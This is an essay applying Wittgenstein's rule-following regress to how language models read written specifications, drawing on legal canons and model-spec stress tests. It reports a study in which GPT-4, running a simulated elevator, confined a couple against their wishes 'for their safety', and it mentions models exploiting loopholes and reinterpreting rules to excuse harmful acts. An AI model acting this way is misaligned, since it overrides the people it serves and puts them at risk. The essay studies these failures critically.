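Logic has a similar regress. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the two characters discuss a short argument from geometry:

A. If two things are both equal to a third, they are equal to each other.

B. Two sides of this triangle are both equal to a third line.

Z. Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks him to grant this as well, and the Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes it in his notebook as C. Achilles then says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise points out that this is another statement he has not yet granted, so Achilles writes it down as D. Months later Achilles is still adding steps, and the notebook contains a thousand and one.

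The Tortoise treats the permission to draw a conclusion as one more premise. If we needed such a premise for every step, we would need another to use that one, and we would never conclude anything. A computer program that checks proofs avoids this. It stores the axioms as data, but moving from "A" and "if A, then Z" to "Z" is an operation the program performs. Adding C, the Tortoise's extra premise, to the data could not replace this operation, because the program needs the operation to use C.

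Achilles warns the Tortoise that Logic will force him to accept Z. Baker and Hacker (2009), in *Wittgenstein*, a commentary on the *Investigations*, reply that logic will not force us, whatever we conclude. Instead, our teachers and peers hold us to the technique of inferring, and there are limits to what anyone would call a correct inference. On this view, someone who grants A, B and C but sees no connection with Z has not learned how to use "if" and does not need a further premise.

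The Tortoise's problem differs slightly from the pharmacy's. Achilles and the Tortoise know which conclusion is in dispute, but the Tortoise declines to draw it. The pharmacy's assistant is willing to act, but its instruction seems to allow several actions. In both cases, someone eventually has to act on a text without relying on another text.

### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Wittgenstein draws this conclusion in the second half of section 201. The fact that we give one interpretation after another, he says, shows that there must be a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation, and we see it in what we call obeying the rule, or going against it, in actual cases. He then proposes to use the word "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. The owner's clarifications are interpretations in this sense, but a hiker who comes to a sign-post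 usually just sees it and turns right, without putting the rule into other words.

In section 198 Wittgenstein suggests that the hiker has been trained to react to the sign-post by turning right. He then objects that training explains only how the hiker came to turn right, not what it is to go by a sign-post. He answers that a person goes by a sign-post only where there is a regular use of sign-posts, a custom. This custom is what the hiker's reaction can agree or conflict with.

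Critics of Kripke rely heavily on this passage. Kripke takes the paradox to be Wittgenstein's own result and the skeptical solution to be a response to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued in 1984 that Wittgenstein meant the paradox to expose a misunderstanding, and that nobody should try to accept it. John McDowell describes the misunderstanding as a dilemma. If understanding a rule always requires an interpretation, either the interpretations go on forever or one of them cannot itself be interpreted, which is a myth. McDowell escapes the dilemma by denying that understanding a rule always requires an interpretation.

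The text favors these critics. *The Paradox in PU § 201* treats section 201 as the conclusion of a debate set out in section 198, where an imagined speaker says that whatever he does accords with the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein replies that this is not what we ought to say.

It is less clear that the critics have answered Kripke's skeptic. They have removed one argument for his conclusion, the argument that nobody can follow a rule because anyone can reinterpret it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if we don't assume that understanding is interpretation, we can still ask what makes standards of correctness possible at all.

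Baker and Hacker answer that a rule has an internal relation to the acts that accord with it. Writing 1002 after 1000 is part of what following "+2" is, so a pupil who writes 1004 is not following that rule. Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, accepts this but argues that a rule determines what is correct only where people already agree, mostly without noticing it, about how to apply it. Drivers at a London intersection don't ask each other which way a sign points, but if they regularly disagreed about it, the sign would be useless.

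For specifications, Malcolm's point seems more useful. People agree so completely about "+2" that saying the rule alone determines the answer does no harm. But if half the pharmacy's staff think that reading out a leaflet is medical advice and half do not, telling them that the rule determines the answer will not help them find it.

Wittgenstein distinguishes two senses of "determine" in section 189. In the first, the order "add 3" determines every step for certain people, meaning that their training leads them all to take the same step. The second sense distinguishes kinds of formula. The formula y = x² determines a value of y for each x, but y ≠ x² does not, however well people agree about how to use it. A specification can therefore fail because its readers lack a common training, or because its wording leaves a choice open even to readers who understand it in the same way.

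### What could play this part in a model?

When a language model receives an instruction, its weights determine what it does with the words, and the weights are not another text that has to be interpreted. A model may interpret a rule in writing before it answers, for example by noting that "advice" probably covers doses, but it eventually stops interpreting and responds. Wittgenstein says something similar about people in section 211 of Philosophical Investigations: "my reasons will soon give out. And then I shall act, without reasons."

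So the regress ends in a trained model, which at some point acts without further interpretation. This isn't enough to make the model's response correct, because a model that had learned a quus-like reading of "recommend" would also act that way. Training would explain that model's response, as it explains the hiker's, but people would still say that the model had misread the rule.

The model's immediate reading of an instruction needs to agree with the one people would give. There is some reason to expect that it will, since pretraining text is full of people giving instructions, carrying them out and complaining when others get them wrong. McDowell calls a person's training an initiation into a custom. Whether a model's training is also an initiation depends on what it takes to belong to a practice, but engineers can test how closely the model's readings agree with people's without answering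 that question.

### The interpretation problem

Some philosophers think the regress has direct consequences for machines. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that any rule or goal is open to an unlimited number of interpretations, and that a capable machine may find a valid one that we do not approve of. A machine told to make as many people as possible happy, and to count smiles as happiness, might paralyze their faces into a smile. They argue that adding restrictions does not solve the problem, because no rule can contain the criteria for its own application.

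They also propose a law of interpretative exposure, under which the risk is proportional to a machine's causal connection to the world. A program that only plays Go can do little harm, however it interprets the rules. The idea is sensible, although "proportional" suggests a precision that nobody has established. A misreading by a more powerful machine is more harmful, but not necessarily more likely.

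Badea and Artus think that people interpret rules using values outside the rules, and that no further rule can express those values. They give the example of the "flying wedge" in American football, in which players linked arms in a V around the ball carrier and charged down the field. The play was legal and effective, but it was dangerous and made the game dull. The authorities banned it to protect qualities such as skill and flair, which appeared nowhere in the rules.

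The wedge is a good example of a rule that fails to serve its purpose, but it isn't obviously a case of interpretation, because the players and the authorities could agree completely about what the rules allowed. A developer would need a new rule to deal with a wedge, but could settle a dispute over whether a leaflet is advice by deciding how an existing rule applies. Badea and Artus count both as interpretation, which makes the problem look more uniform than it is.

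A more general reply is that a misreading can be possible without being likely. "Do not give medical advice" has infinitely many readings, including the one about the ten-thousandth customer, but no employee has adopted that one. People also give each other only finite instructions, and their shared training makes most of their readings agree. We therefore cannot infer how often a given model will choose a bad reading from the number of possible readings.

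But some misreadings do occur. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. After being told that some time had passed, it released them on the grounds that confinement was now doing more harm than good. This reading is a more realistic danger than a quus-like one because it has some basis in the law, which does forbid harmful inaction.

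Badea and Artus recommend showing a machine what to do as well as telling it, to help it develop a virtuous character. This resembles Wittgenstein's emphasis on training. However, examples also fit many rules, so showing changes which misreadings are likely but does not remove the problem.

### A stress test of specifications

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, looked for places where specifications give too little guidance. They paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then generated over 300,000 requests in which it is hard to satisfy both values in a pair. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

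They put the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favored a value on a scale from 0 to 6. On the pricing question, Claude Opus 4 argued for lower prices for the poor, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. In more than 220,000 cases, at least two models differed meaningfully. In more than 70,000, the differences were much larger, and some models favored a value that others opposed.

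The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. Each company also has its own principles and training data, so the disagreement may not come from models reading the same text differently. Every model refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming, so the models agreed more where the companies' aims are plain.

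A test of five OpenAI models against the company's published Model Spec is more relevant to the question. Cases in which all five violated it were 5 to 13 times more common among the requests that caused high disagreement. Many of these cases involved a conflict between principles. For example, the Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions, but also restricted dangerous information. A model asked for something risky but useful in legitimate research goes against the first principle if it refuses and may go against the second if it complies.

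Zhang and colleagues say that models trained on similar principles should not diverge dramatically unless those principles are contradictory or ambiguous. This claim is too strong, because networks trained identically except for their random seeds can diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining data and other parts of the training may contribute to the divergence.

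The best evidence about interpretation comes from the judges. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the same answers and the same Model Spec and decided whether each answer complied. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.42:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If judges would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.42 means that any two agree about 71% of the time. In one case, two judges disagreed even though both could quote the Model Spec in their support. Gemini approved an answer that pushed back against the user's request, and Gemini cited a principle that the model should behave like a conscientious employee. Claude objected that the user had only asked for a change to a text he had supplied, which the Model Spec allows.

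Malcolm cites Wittgenstein's remark that people don't come to blows over whether someone has complied with a rule. That is true of the rule "+2", but these judges often disagreed. Some of their disagreements may have been plain mistakes, which better models would make less often, but better models would not remove a contradiction from the text or settle a case its authors left open.

### Methods from the courts

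Courts have long had to apply unclear texts, and He et al. borrow two of their methods. The researchers begin with Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced. In one stage, a model judges which of two responses better follows a written principle, and these judgments serve as feedback for reinforcement learning. If the principle is to minimize harm, and the judge sometimes counts only physical harm but at other times includes damage to a reputation, the model in training will receive conflicting feedback about the same kind of response. Its inductive bias will then have to settle whether damage to a reputation counts as harm.

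The first borrowed method is to rewrite the rule. Government agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations, and legislatures amend laws that courts have found hard to apply. A computer pipeline from He and colleagues revises a rule to reduce disagreement about what complies with it. The second method is to keep the rule as written and instruct the judge how to read it. Lawyers call such instructions canons of construction. One of them, the absurdity doctrine, lets a court depart from the wording if following it would lead to a result no reasonable person could endorse. This doctrine would let the pharmacy's assistant tell the man with chest pain to call an ambulance.

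The researchers tested both methods on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each scenario, a panel of models judged whether a response complied with a rule, and the researchers measured the panel's disagreement as the entropy of its verdicts. With two possible verdicts, entropy is 1 bit if the panel splits evenly, about 0.47 bits if it splits nine to one, and 0 if it is unanimous. Both methods significantly reduced the entropy.

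The result shows why the regress is less of an obstacle in practice than it looks. A canon is itself text, so a skeptic can reinterpret "reasonable person" as easily as "advice". But adding a canon can still help if readers agree more about its words, or about the cases those words bring to mind, than they did about the rule's original wording.

However, judges can agree on a wrong reading. If every judge took "medical advice" to include any mention of health, the entropy of their verdicts would be zero, but the assistant would refuse to say where the plasters are. Similar models may share a misreading because they learned from similar text. Checking whether a revised rule is read as intended requires comparing the panel's verdicts with those of the people who wanted the rule.

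He and his colleagues also observe that courts can consult a record of what legislators discussed, while Constitutional AI, as they describe it, has no such record. Developers can supply something similar by publishing their reasons. Courts also follow their earlier decisions, so one court's ruling on a hard case guides later courts. A developer could keep a file of decided cases too, although a judge would still have to decide which earlier case a new one resembles.

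### Instructions for reading the instructions

Developers have included instructions for interpretation in the specifications themselves. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret unclear passages in the way that makes the document the most coherent version of itself. Claude should judge this using the text, Anthropic's explanations, the company's views about particular cases, and Claude's own understanding of the company's broader intentions. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and to consider their context and the likely goals of the people involved.

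We can test the first of these on the pharmacy's rule. "Decline every question" is a coherent reading of a policy against medical advice, with no contradictions or exceptions. A sensible employee rejects it because she knows enough about shops to see that nobody would install an assistant to answer no questions. She can't learn that from the rule's wording. If the owner adds that the most coherent reading is the one that best serves the pharmacy's purposes, a reader must still weigh helping customers against protecting them. The clause doesn't escape the regress, because readers can apply it as intended only if they already share much of the author's sense of what fits with what.

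An appeal to "spirit" relies on the same thing, but it can still change what a reader does. A model that has found a loophole might otherwise justify using it by pointing to the wording, as some models did when they reinterpreted rules to excuse a harmful act. The appeal to spirit makes that defense fail by the specification's own standard. But a model biased toward a particular result may find it easier to justify that result by the spirit of a rule than by its letter. Judges also disagree about how much weight to give each, despite their shared legal training. Textualists give priority to the wording of a law and purposivists to its aim.

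Both clauses direct the model to intentions that lie partly outside the text, so neither implies that the text is sufficient. The method of He and colleagues would show how much such a clause helps. A panel could judge the same cases with and without the clause, and the developer could compare both sets of verdicts with those the specification's writers would give.

In section 210, Wittgenstein mentions another way to resolve a real doubt. A pupil who thinks of several readings can ask the teacher, who can answer. The pharmacy's assistant could refer doubtful questions to the pharmacist on duty, but only if it identifies them as doubtful. If it treats reading from a leaflet as obviously allowed, it will read out the adult dose to the mother of the 13-year-old without consulting anyone.
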